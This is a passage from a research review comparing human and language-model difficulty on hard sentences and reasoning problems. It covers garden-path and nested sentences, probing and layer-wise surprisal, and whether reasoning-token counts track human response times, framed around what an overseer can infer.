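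People and models read under different conditions. People saw each word for 0.4 seconds, followed by a blank screen for 0.1 seconds, and could not go back. They then had five seconds to answer, and silence counted as a wrong answer. The models received the whole sentence and the question together. Being unable to go back is a particular handicap on garden-path sentences, because eye tracking shows that readers who have trouble with them often reread.

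People could still understand at least some of what the display showed them. In the earlier study, which used the same timing, they correctly answered 95.4 per cent of simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" But a reader could understand that much and still lack the time to revise a first impression.

Pressure may also make people rely more on what is plausible. In Emura and Sugawara (2026), *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, people read sentences whose words alternated with pieces of simple sums. When they had to solve the sums instead of ignoring them, accuracy fell from 88 to 82 per cent on plausible sentences and from 84 to 75 per cent on implausible ones like "The cocktail blended the bartender". Only 14 people remained after exclusions, too few for a statistical test. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini also made more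 errors on implausible sentences when they had to solve the sums, though the last two still made very few. Four other models did about as badly when told to ignore the sums as when told to solve them, so the interruptions alone seem to have caused their errors.

The human scores therefore come from people who read each sentence quickly and only once. An overseer can reread a difficult sentence and would probably do better, but Amouyal and colleagues did not test anyone who could reread. It is also uncertain how extra time would affect the baselines. People might notice that they can't tell from the sentence what the man hunted, as GPT-5 apparently did at high effort.

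### Deeper nesting

GPT-5 scored 98 per cent on double centre embedding at either effort level, but every question was about the innermost clause. In "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", that clause is "the student liked", where the subject and verb are next to each other. Questions about the man or the teacher would require connecting words that are further apart.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked models about every noun in sentences with one to six nested clauses. Some questions were as simple as "What did the dog do?", while others were about the chain of events that led to an action. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored around 80 per cent on sentences with one nested clause and between 24 and 52 per cent on sentences with six. Reasoning improved their accuracy.

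Half the sentences described unlikely events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. With one or two nested clauses, the models without reasoning did about equally well on likely and unlikely events. With three or more, they did better on likely events, and at six the gap was over nine points. As they got worse at parsing the structure, they seem to have relied more on what usually happens. The human comparison had only three people per sentence and showed no consistent difference between likely and unlikely events.

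Practice also changes the result. In an earlier comparison, people had received training on nested sentences and the models had not. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) gave the model Chinchilla a few examples in its prompt, and it then did as well as people or better. In *Sparks of pure competence in LLMs*, Hardt (2025) found almost perfect performance when models had examples to follow. Amouyal and colleagues kept all seven structures out of their example questions, so the models they tested answered without such help.

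Nested sentences also produce an illusion that affects people more than large models. "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack" is missing a verb for "the nurse". English readers tend to find it easier to understand than the complete version, which has "admitted" before "met". *The Missing-VP/NP Illusion Through the Lens of Language Models* found no such effect in the surprisals of pretrained models reading English, but did find it in small recurrent networks trained on at most 10 million tokens. An overseer might therefore approve a sentence with a missing verb where a large model's surprisal would have been high.

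### When the "wrong" reading is the intended one

The depth-charge questions raise a different doubt about scoring, because people rarely intend the literal meaning. Paape reports in *When Transformer models are more compositional than humans* that people asked to complete "No head injury is too trivial to be ___" choose "ignored" or something similar about 80 per cent of the time. They presumably mean that head injuries matter.

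*What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions* (2026), also by Paape, describes three explanations. Readers may process the sentence shallowly, letting "no" cancel whatever seems to need cancelling. They may assume the speaker made a slip and silently correct it. Or the whole pattern may have become an idiom, whose meaning people learn as a unit. The usual human answer is plainly a mistake only under the first explanation, and it is correct if the pattern is an idiom.

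Results from models don't settle the question. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) compared the surprisal of the last word in 32 such sentences with its surprisal in sensible and senseless variants. Paape reports that this study and his own earlier one found the illusion in several models, but more weakly than in people, and that the models also struggled with ordinary sentences containing negation.

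In his 2026 experiments, Paape collected the 50 most likely continuations of openings such as "No detail is too small to be" and checked whether they were words like "noticed", which fit the literal meaning, or words like "missed". The smaller Pythia models mostly produced words like "noticed". Larger ones moved towards "missed", though even the largest, with 12 billion parameters, was less consistent than people. One would expect this if the models were learning a rare idiom. People also sometimes accept "The shareholders that no executives misled have ever filed a suit", where "ever" is ungrammatical, but this illusion instead weakened as the models grew and was absent in the largest.

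Not all the newer models continue the trend towards the human reading. GPT-4o, which does no reasoning, scored 32 per cent on the depth-charge questions, close to the human score of 28. GPT-5 scored 83 at low effort. By the study's scoring this is a large improvement, but it might not be one in practice. One of the test sentences is "No error is too small to be disregarded". An overseer who gave a model this sentence as an instruction would want to hear about every error, but a model that followed its literal meaning would report none.

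### Constructions that are hard only for models

Because Amouyal and colleagues chose structures that people find hard, their study could not find any that are hard only for models. Hwang (2026, *Acta Psychologica*) reports some possible examples among less common constructions. One is gapping, which leaves out a repeated verb ("Ann ordered soup and Ben salad"). Another is sluicing, which leaves out most of a question ("Someone called, but I don't know who"). The models often rejected grammatical sentences of these kinds and accepted interpretations that the sentences could not have. People clearly distinguished the possible interpretations from the impossible ones. Larger models judged grammar better, but neither size nor reasoning improved their interpretations. An overseer would read such sentences easily, and so would see no reason to check how a model had interpreted them.

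## What happens inside a model when it reads a hard sentence

A model that fails on the same sentences as people may process them in a similar way, or it may use a different process that happens to fail in the same places. If the process is similar, the match is more likely to extend to untested sentences. If not, the match may disappear when the type of sentence changes, as it did when researchers testing verb agreement switched from prepositional phrases to relative clauses.

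Researchers can look for the process directly because they can record every number a model computes. Each layer of a transformer updates a list of numbers, called activations, that represents a word in context. It does this partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier words. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict some property, such as whether a word is the subject. A second network can rewrite the activations as a much longer list that is almost all zeros for any given word, and the entries in this list are called sparse features. A single unit in a language model can respond to several unrelated things (one responded to song meanings, objects in containers and historical dates), but a sparse feature is more likely to respond to only one.

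### Two readings at once

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used sparse features to study how Pythia-70m (70 million parameters) and Gemma 2 2B (about 2 billion) process garden path sentences. They stopped each sentence just before the word that reveals its structure, as in "After the politician signed the bill". A comma could come next if the politician signed the bill, or "was" if the bill is the subject of a new clause. The difference between the two probabilities measures which reading the model favours. Pythia favoured the misleading reading here, but not in "The guitarist knew the song", a type that people also find easier. Hanna and Mueller left out "fed"-type sentences because neither continuation was likely in them.

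They then looked for the features behind this preference by estimating how much setting each feature to zero would change it. They kept 65 features for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences, and labelled each by hand after looking at the text that activated it most. Most responded to a single word. One responded to "the", and it affected the model's preference even though that word fits both readings equally well. In later layers, some features responded to subjects, some to objects and some to the ends of subordinate clauses.

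Hanna and Mueller tested whether these later features affect the prediction by altering them while the model was running. In the "signed" sentences, they turned the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and moved the signal for the end of the clause from "bill" back to "signed". These changes made Pythia favour "was". The opposite kind of change made it favour the misleading reading of the "knew" sentences, while altering the same number of random features had no effect.

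Without any alteration, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average, so at least some sentences must have activated features for both. The model therefore seems to keep both readings available, as surprisal theory assumes people do. But Hanna and Mueller point out that a model can represent two readings without recognising that they conflict, and they leave open whether this model recognises the conflict.

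Hanna and Mueller trained probes of the kind Eisape and colleagues (2022) used to recover sentence structure from a model's activations. These probes take the activations for two words and estimate the probability of each possible grammatical link between them. The misleading reading makes "bill" the object of "signed", while the correct one leaves the two words unlinked. The probes gave both possibilities some probability at every layer except the last, where they worked poorly. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, who varied the number of parses in their own models, cite a 2021 study by Aina and Linzen as further evidence that language models can keep several structures available.

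Eisape and colleagues also altered activations, but Hanna and Mueller object that the probe Eisape and colleagues used assumes a particular parsing procedure that the model probably doesn't follow. Sparse features avoid that assumption, but Hanna and Mueller's selection left out some features that affect the model's preference. On their measure, a score of 1 would mean that the selected features reproduced the preference exactly. The scores were 0.20 for the "knew" sentences and 3.48 for the "signed" sentences.

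### Answering a question about the sentence

A transformer of this kind computes the activations for each word from that word and the ones before it. When it reaches "was", it can't change what it computed at "bill", so any correction has to happen at later words. Hanna and Mueller looked for two kinds of correction. In repair, the model would reuse the subject and object features from its first reading, perhaps ignoring some, while in reanalysis it would compute new ones.

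They gave the models complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked either "Did the boy smile?" (yes) or "Did the boy feed the chicken?" (no). Pythia scored 50 per cent, often because it gave the same answer to every question. Gemma scored 83 per cent on the "knew" type and 71 per cent on the "signed" type, so they studied how Gemma produced its answers.

The features that drove Gemma's answers had zero overlap with those behind its first reading for the "knew" sentences, and 0.2 per cent overlap for the "signed" sentences. Turning the original subject and object features up or down hardly changed its accuracy, which is evidence against repair. There was little sign of reanalysis either, because the most influential new features were unrelated to sentence structure. Many pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no", and some of the "yes" features also responded to phrases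 such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

A model can therefore use sentence structure to predict the next word but make little use of it when answering a question about the same sentence. So an overseer can't take fluent continuations as evidence that a model will answer correctly. However, the search may have missed some features. Half the correct answers were "yes" and half "no", so Gemma could not have scored 83 per cent without using something about the sentences. Hanna and Mueller also don't rule out reanalysis, though a lack of it would also fit Ding's finding that a rejected reading keeps influencing what a model writes next.

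### Attention as memory retrieval

Timkey and Linzen's single-head network relied on a likeness between attention and human memory retrieval. Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, had proposed that ordinary transformers share it. The weights that a head gives to the available words add up to 1, and a noun that resembles the subject should draw some of the weight away from it. Ryu and Lewis measure how widely the weight is spread using entropy:

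entropy = −Σ weight × log₂(weight)

If one noun gets 90 per cent of the attention weight and another gets 10 per cent, the entropy of the attention is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Ryu and Lewis found that attention was more spread out when the sentence contained a similar distracting noun, as the retrieval account predicts.

The proposal helps explain where retrieval cues come from. In earlier retrieval models, researchers specify cues such as "subject" and "plural" themselves, but a transformer learns its own by predicting the next word. The proposal also connects two theories that researchers had mostly treated separately, because the same network provides both surprisal and a measure of retrieval difficulty. *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval* (Ryu and Lewis, 2022) reports that the entropy of attention helps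 predict reading times independently of surprisal. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention over grammatical units predicted reading times better than attention over plain tokens. Each kind of attention contributed independently to the predictions, so people may search memory for both words and larger structures.

Competition between nouns doesn't always slow people down. Yoshida and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "was complaining" more slowly when the sentence contained a second noun, "warehouse", that could also serve as a subject. In agreement attraction, a competing noun speeds reading up. If attention spreads out in both cases, entropy alone can't predict whether people will read faster or slower.

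Attention weights also show where a head gets its information but not how much that information affects the prediction, since later layers may not use it. And a model with attention does not necessarily make the same errors as people, as von der Malsburg and Padó's results on relative clauses show. Researchers also dispute the account of human memory. Turk and Neu mention rival theories that better explain why agreement depends partly on meaning, for example on whether people think of a group as one unit or as separate members.

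### Surprisal from intermediate layers

Most comparisons with reading times use the probabilities from a model's last layer. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, tested whether earlier layers match people better. One of their methods, the logit lens, feeds the activations at an intermediate layer into the model's final output step, skipping the layers in between. This gives a probability for every possible next word, and therefore a surprisal. Intermediate layers may encode information differently from the last one, so a second method, the tuned lens, first applies a correction, fitted separately for each layer to bring its predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. Neither method uses human data to obtain the probabilities.

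Kuribayashi and colleagues applied the logit lens to 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, ranging from 14 million to 66 billion parameters. The table shows how well surprisal from different layers fitted three sets of human data, averaged over the models. Higher numbers mean a better fit, but only numbers in the same row can be compared.

| Human data | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
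|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, time before the eyes first leave the word | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories, Maze task | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |

For ordinary reading, the last layers fitted human data worst. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer instead, larger models generally fitted the data as well as smaller ones or better. This suggests that large models had fitted poorly partly because only the last layer was considered. However, larger models still fitted the Maze results for Natural Stories worse than smaller ones did.

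Choosing the best layer after seeing the results can favour larger models, because they tend to have more layers and so more chances of a good score by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because in models with at least a billion parameters, around 80 per cent of the inner layers typically fitted reading times better than the last layer of any model in the same family.

It is less clear what the improvement shows about human reading. Surprisal from early layers was closer to that of a two-word n-gram model, while surprisal from later layers was closer to that of the most accurate model in the study. The better fit came mainly from long and uncommon words. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers use less context, much as people do because of their limited memory. But Michaelov and Levy's n-gram explanation predicts the same result even if readers have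 forgotten nothing. An early layer may fit reading times better simply because it predicts words less accurately, as a small model does. This evidence is not enough to call large models "human-like internally".

Quick measurements, such as self-paced reading and the first look at a word, generally matched earlier layers, while slower ones, such as the Maze task and the N400 brain response, tended to match later layers. This could explain why better models predict the N400 well but reading times badly. But in one N400 dataset the earliest layers did best, and some other measurements, such as the time spent on a word when the eyes return to it, did not clearly follow the pattern. In tests of multilingual models in 13 languages, the best layer was usually not the last, but it tended to be later than in the English tests, and in several languages larger models still fitted worse than smaller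 ones.

### Testing the result on new texts and models

Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, dealt with the statistical objection by choosing each model's best layer using 11 texts and testing it on the twelfth, repeating this until they had tested every text. They used 12 newer models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and eye-tracking data from people reading English as a second language, analysing readers with large and small English vocabularies separately. The chosen layer beat the last one in 21 of 24 comparisons, but the largest improvement reduced the prediction error by only about 2.5 per cent. So the advantage of inner layers carries over to new texts, though it makes little practical difference for these readers.

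The best layer also depends on the model and the material. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) found that surprisal from later layers worked best in two smaller models. They note that this agrees with Kuribayashi and colleagues' earlier finding that the best layer comes earlier in larger models. Hayakawa and Saggion cite a 2026 follow-up by Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues, in which later layers best matched people's difficulty with hard sentence structures. So no single layer can stand in for a human reader, because the layers that best predict ordinary reading are not the ones that best predict difficulty with sentences such as garden paths.

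An effect that is missing at a model's last layer doesn't always appear at earlier layers. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) tested how a word's informativeness affects whether models expect it, and found that an effect missing at the last layer was missing at earlier ones too.

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, used all the layers together. A transformer puts every word through the same number of layers, however hard the word is, but its prediction may settle early for one word and late for another. They measured this with resolution depth, the average position of the changes in a word's surprisal, weighted by their size:

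resolution depth = Σ (position of change × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

Positions run from 0 at the bottom of the model to 1 at the top. Suppose a model has four layers, and a word's surprisal starts at 12 bits and is 6, 5, 5 and 4 bits after successive layers. Most of the change happens early, and the resolution depth is 0.25. If the surprisal instead goes from 12 to 11, 11, 10 and 4, the depth is 0.75. Both words end with the same surprisal, so surprisal theory predicts the same reading time for both, other things being equal.

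Across ten models and eight English reading datasets, people read words with greater resolution depth more slowly than equally surprising words that the model settled in earlier layers. The effect disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers, and untrained networks did not show it. But the effect was very small, as resolution depth improved predictions of reading times only about 2 per cent as much as surprisal did. The improvement for GPT-2 depended on one dataset, and the improvement for Pythia depended on another. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of possible ones, the average improvement was not reliably above zero.

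Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, report a similar result for tasks such as recall and reasoning. They tested 20 models and predicted human responses better when they used measures of how a model's prediction develops over the layers as well as measures from the last layer. These studies are good evidence that the layers contain information about human difficulty, but weaker evidence that people and models go through similar steps. Something else that makes a word slow to read, such as its grammatical role, could also make the model settle on its prediction in a later layer.

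### Reading problem difficulty from a model's activations

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, studied whole problems rather than single words. They trained linear probes on 60 models to predict each problem's difficulty from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. For each problem set, they trained the probes on some problems and tested them on others. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty for the best probe on each set.

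| Problems | Source of the difficulty scores | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AMC (competition mathematics) | People's results | 0.88 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | People's results | 0.81 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Language models' results | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than model difficulty. But the human and model scores are for different problems, and that difference could explain the gap. School problems may vary less in difficulty than competition problems, which would make them harder to rank. Lugoloobi and Russell acknowledge that model results may also be noisier. A fairer test would use human and model scores for the same problems.

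Even a correlation of 0.88 doesn't show that a model uses difficulty when it solves a problem. Its activations have to carry a lot of information about the wording, and harder problems may be longer or contain more advanced notation. A probe could predict difficulty from such clues even if nothing in the model combined them into a judgement of difficulty. Researchers train the probe to extract difficulty, but the model's later layers may not extract it. A model may also use information for one task and not for another. Gemma's subject and object features influenced the next word, but changing them had little effect on its answers to questions.

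To find out whether a model uses the information about difficulty that a probe detects, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's answers change. Lugoloobi and Russell did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, by pushing its activations along the direction that their probe associated with difficulty. Pushing them towards "easy" improved accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems. On one problem, the unaltered model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached the length limit, while the altered model wrote some code and reached the correct answer, 64.

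The direction therefore affects what the model does, but the effect may have little to do with difficulty. The push also made the model write less text and more code, and made it less likely to repeat itself endlessly, and any of these changes could have raised its score. The result also comes from a single small model, so it may not hold for others. Lugoloobi and Russell cite earlier work in which models did poorly when asked directly how hard a problem was, so even if a model has information about difficulty, it may not be able to report it.

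Lugoloobi and Russell also followed the same model through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. As the model's accuracy rose, the probe for human difficulty got better and the probe for model difficulty got worse. Difficulty scores based on older models' failures may stop applying to a model as it improves.

A probe for human difficulty mostly predicts what people would struggle with, which an overseer may already be able to guess from reading the problem. To serve as a warning, a probe would have to predict the errors of the model under review. Even the GSM8K scores don't test this, because they come from the results of many other models.

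## Whether reasoning models work longer on what people find hard

Few overseers can inspect a model's activations, but many can see how many tokens a reasoning model generated before it answered. If models generate more tokens on the problems people find hard, overseers can at least use their own sense of difficulty to judge where a model worked longest. Since late 2025, researchers have tested this on about ten kinds of problem. On most of them, models generate more reasoning tokens on problems that take people longer, though the correlation across individual problems is often weak.

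### Removing the effect of length

Researchers give the same problems to people and to a model, average people's response times for each problem, and correlate those averages with the model's token counts. They usually take logarithms first, because both measures include a few very large values.

Differences in problem length can produce a correlation between people's response times and a model's token counts that has nothing to do with difficulty. People need more time to read longer problems, and a model may write more because there is more to restate. In the abductive reasoning experiment, length had a correlation of 0.669 with response time. If length also had a correlation of 0.6 with a model's token count, time and tokens would have a correlation of about 0.4 (0.669 × 0.6) even if every problem were equally hard for its length.

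The usual remedy is a partial correlation. Researchers predict response time from length, predict tokens from length, and correlate what the two predictions leave unexplained:

partial r = (r(time, tokens) − r(time, length) × r(tokens, length)) / √[(1 − r(time, length)²) × (1 − r(tokens, length)²)]

In the example, a raw correlation of 0.6 between time and tokens would shrink to 0.33. The correction can also remove too much. A sum with three numbers is longer than a sum with two, but it also takes more steps, so a partial correlation removes some of the real difficulty along with the reading time.

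### Seven kinds of problem

Most of this work follows from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues published in November 2025. They compared models with people on seven kinds of problem: sums written in digits, sums written in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and the ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid becomes another and applies the same change to a new grid. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1, and they repeated the comparison with five other open models.

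Hu and Wang report that the number of tokens R1 generated correlated with human response times. The correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across tasks, comparing each task's average token count with its average response time.

The second figure, 0.97, is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven points, and averaging over many problems removes most of the noise. According to MIT News, arithmetic took the least effort and the ARC puzzles the most, for people and models alike. A model could get much of that correlation just by writing little for sums and a lot for grids. The 0.57 is more relevant to an overseer who checks a stack of similar problems and needs to know which of them are harder than the rest. A correlation of that size means that human times account for about a third of the variation in token counts.

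The correlation also varies by task. When Wang reanalysed the ARC puzzles, the rank correlations for five reasoning models were only 0.16 to 0.30. DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning stage, had a correlation of −0.05. It solved fewer than one puzzle in twenty, so the length of its output probably had little to do with what made a puzzle hard.

### Choosing the likelier explanation

Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for something. In one problem from *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the second is the right answer. The experiment used 160 such problems, and each of 120 people answered 40 of them.

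These problems make a useful test because their form doesn't show how hard they are. A model could learn that certain types of syllogism are difficult and write more whenever one appears, without doing extra work to solve it, but this would be harder to do with the problem about Alec's phone.

The table gives the correlation between tokens and human response time after removing length, along with each model's accuracy. People averaged 78.8 per cent.

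| Model | Partial correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | 82.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 89.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 | 88.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20 | 83.8% |

All eight correlations are statistically reliable, so length does not explain the whole match. Training a model to reason may not explain it either. V3 lacks that training and was only told to think step by step, yet the difference between V3 and R1 was small enough to be due to chance.

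A single run gives a noisy token count. Averaging the counts from 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, sampled with some randomness, raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. Qwen3-32B's correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.32, and R1's hardly changed. An overseer normally sees one run, so the lower figures are closer to what they would get in practice.

### Judging offensive posts

Developers train reasoning models mainly on problems with answers that a program can check. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, tested a judgement with no right answer. In the experiment, 1,854 people were given pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs.

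Davidson set the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from response times. If one post contains a racist slur and the other a mild insult, the judge can usually decide from the slur alone. If both contain the same slur, the judge has to weigh other things, such as the topic or the replies. The pairs were all similar in length, which mostly controls for length.

People took 31 per cent longer when the slurs were the same. All six models also generated more tokens, from 51 per cent more (Gemini) to 306 per cent more (Qwen 3.5 9B). Summaries of Gemini's reasoning mentioned replies and like counts more often for these pairs, as one would expect if the model had turned to other evidence.

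For single decisions, the correlation between people's response times and model token counts was 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of offensive language, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93, and it was still 0.72 to 0.88 without the pairs that shared a slur. A single response time depends on how fast the person reads and whether they were distracted, and averaging roughly a thousand decisions per combination removes most of that variation.

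Davidson suggests that moderators could pick out cases for human review by looking for those where the model reasons at length. The high correlations only weakly support this, because they describe kinds of case, which a moderator could sort by checking which slurs the posts contain. Token counts would be more useful if they also identified the hard pairs within each kind. The low correlations don't settle whether token counts can do this, because they compare the model with one person's noisy response time.

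### Changing the effort setting

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that the tokens may not measure necessary work. They varied how much GPT-OSS-120B reasoned on six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks, including a condition with no reasoning, and accuracy barely changed on five of them. On 12 sums, the model also used about as many tokens for one-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit ones. Reasoning does matter on some material, as GPT-5's improvement on garden path sentences showed.

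One explanation for why reasoning models work longer on problems that take people longer is that the training data paired harder problems with longer worked solutions, and the models reproduce those lengths. Hu and Wang cite a result that counts against this. When researchers trained smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's output, the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 in the original models to 0.34 in the imitators. If copying long solutions were enough to produce the match, the correlation should have fallen less. Reinforcement learning seems to contribute something that imitation does not.

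In their own experiment, Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on the effort setting, an option on some models that controls how much they reason. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six tasks. The correlation between task averages was 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892 respectively. Correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, but each task's correlation stayed about the same at every setting. Hu and Wang conclude that a model learns during training how to divide its effort among problems, and that the setting only limits the total.

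The experiment is a poor test of that conclusion because the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the average token count was practically the same at high and low effort. Hu and Wang had said in their methods that an unchanged match would be uninformative if this happened. Their statistical comparisons of the settings were also inconclusive and did not control for length.

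The abductive experiment included a smaller test of the effort setting. GPT-OSS-20B had a partial correlation with human times of 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high effort, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The setting did affect performance here, raising accuracy on the third of problems that people found hardest from 54 to 69 per cent. This is better evidence that the correlation holds when effort changes, though it comes from one model.

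Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more informative than their effort comparison. They compared addition versus subtraction, sums without carrying versus sums with carrying, two numbers versus three, and one-digit versus two-digit numbers. They made each comparison for problems in digits and in words, with both models at all three effort settings, for a total of 48. In 47 of them, the models used more tokens on the version that people find harder. Because the settings made so little difference, these amount to 16 comparisons repeated three times, but it is still a strong result that all 16 matched human difficulty at low effort.

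Some of this effect could be due to length, because a third number makes a problem longer. Carrying is less confounded by length. It reliably slowed people down when the sums were written in digits but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts followed the same pattern, but the smaller model's did not.

Vankov and colleagues' finding about two-digit sums need not contradict this. A model can write slightly more for two-digit numbers, an increase in the same direction as the human slowdown but much smaller. With only 12 sums, a small increase would be easy to miss.

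### Invented words

Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, reported a task on which the match mostly disappeared. They used data from an earlier study of Italian speakers and made-up words. In the first experiment, people saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", seemed closer in meaning. In the second, people saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Each experiment had 50 items and 60 participants, who answered by intuition.

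These questions have no correct answers, but people don't choose at random. When Chen and colleagues split the participants in half, the two groups' choices correlated at about 0.85 in the first experiment and 0.90 in the second. Italian speakers evidently get similar hints of meaning from spelling.

Chen and colleagues gave the items to DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini with two prompts, one of which told the model to answer as a native speaker would.

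| Correlation of tokens with human time | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, plain prompt | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1, native-speaker prompt | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| o4-mini, plain prompt | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| o4-mini, native-speaker prompt | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Only the 0.28 result was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.046). With eight tests, one such result could easily occur by chance. In the second experiment, o4-mini used more tokens on items that divided people more evenly, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.29, but R1 showed no such pattern in either experiment.

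Fifty items are too few to rule out a modest match. With that many items, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, and several models in the abductive experiment would have missed or barely passed that threshold. The result for o4-mini is therefore ambiguous. The result for R1 is more convincing because its four correlations average almost zero, whereas the model reached 0.33 on abductive problems.

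### What separates these tasks?

Models clearly reasoned longer about the offensive posts that people found hard, even though such posts have no right answer, so having a right answer doesn't explain why only some tasks show this match. Agreement among people about what is hard isn't enough to produce it either, since they largely agreed about invented words, where the match was not clear.

A better explanation is that models' effort matches people's when both get their answers from the same information and working through it in words helps. Sums have steps to carry out, and a pair of posts has topics and replies to compare. An invented word has only its spelling, which a model does not process as a reader does. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4o divides "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which leaves a real Italian suffix intact, but divides "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and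 "ipe", which give no clues. They also suggest that models trained mostly on English may have learned too little about Italian spelling.

The models' answers fit this explanation. In the first experiment, R1 agreed with individual participants about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. A model that can't find the clues people use has no reason to work longer when those clues are faint. The weak match on ARC puzzles may have a similar cause, since solving them depends heavily on visual and spatial intuitions. (Hu and Wang left them out for that reason.)

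No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly. Researchers could test it by comparing invented words whose suffixes stay intact as tokens with invented words whose suffixes are split. If the explanation is right, the match should be stronger for the words with intact suffixes.

### What longer reasoning means for the answer

People and models can match in effort while using different methods, just as a walker and a bus both take longer over a longer route. De Varda and colleagues accept this, and in their replies to critics they claim only that people and models distribute effort in similar ways. They also told MIT News that a model's reasoning often contains mistakes or nonsense even when its answer is right, so they suspect the real computation happens elsewhere.

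Similar effort doesn't guarantee similar errors either, though both appeared in the abductive experiment. People averaged 82.5 per cent on the problems that R1 got right and 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong. The difference is large, but R1 made only 17 errors. On problems where people do no better than a coin toss, the official answer may also not be the best one. The two kinds of similarity can also change in opposite directions. When R1 and Qwen3-32B were run with much more randomness than their developers recommend, their token counts matched human times slightly better than with no randomness, but their errors matched human errors slightly less well.

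A match with human effort also does not show that an answer is correct. In the abductive experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had the closest match of the eight models and the lowest accuracy, though the accuracies were too close together for the ranking to mean much.

Wang's comparison of successful and failed attempts at the ARC puzzles is stronger evidence. People's successes lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failures on the same puzzle, while the models' failures were on average more than twice as long as their successes. Part of the models' gap arises because hard puzzles lead to both long reasoning and failure, but failed attempts were still longer when Wang compared different models on the same puzzle. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the data can't show whether a model writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same one.

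This is not a general rule. When Wang analysed people and models separately on relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer than unsuccessful ones in both groups. The result for models is shaky because each model made only five to eight errors.

The wording of a model's reasoning may be more useful to an overseer than its length. Among ARC attempts of similar length, the failed ones contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually". Failed attempts at relational problems contained more repetition. An overseer who can read the reasoning could look for both signs, but Wang did not test how many wrong answers this would catch.

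## Whether tasks that are hard for people are the ones models get wrong

An overseer mostly wants to know which answers are wrong, and how long a model reasons is only an indirect sign of that. Studies that compare people and models item by item generally find that models make more errors on the items people find hard. But models also miss some items that almost everyone gets right, and the best models now solve most of the items that people get wrong.

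### Five tasks and 32 models

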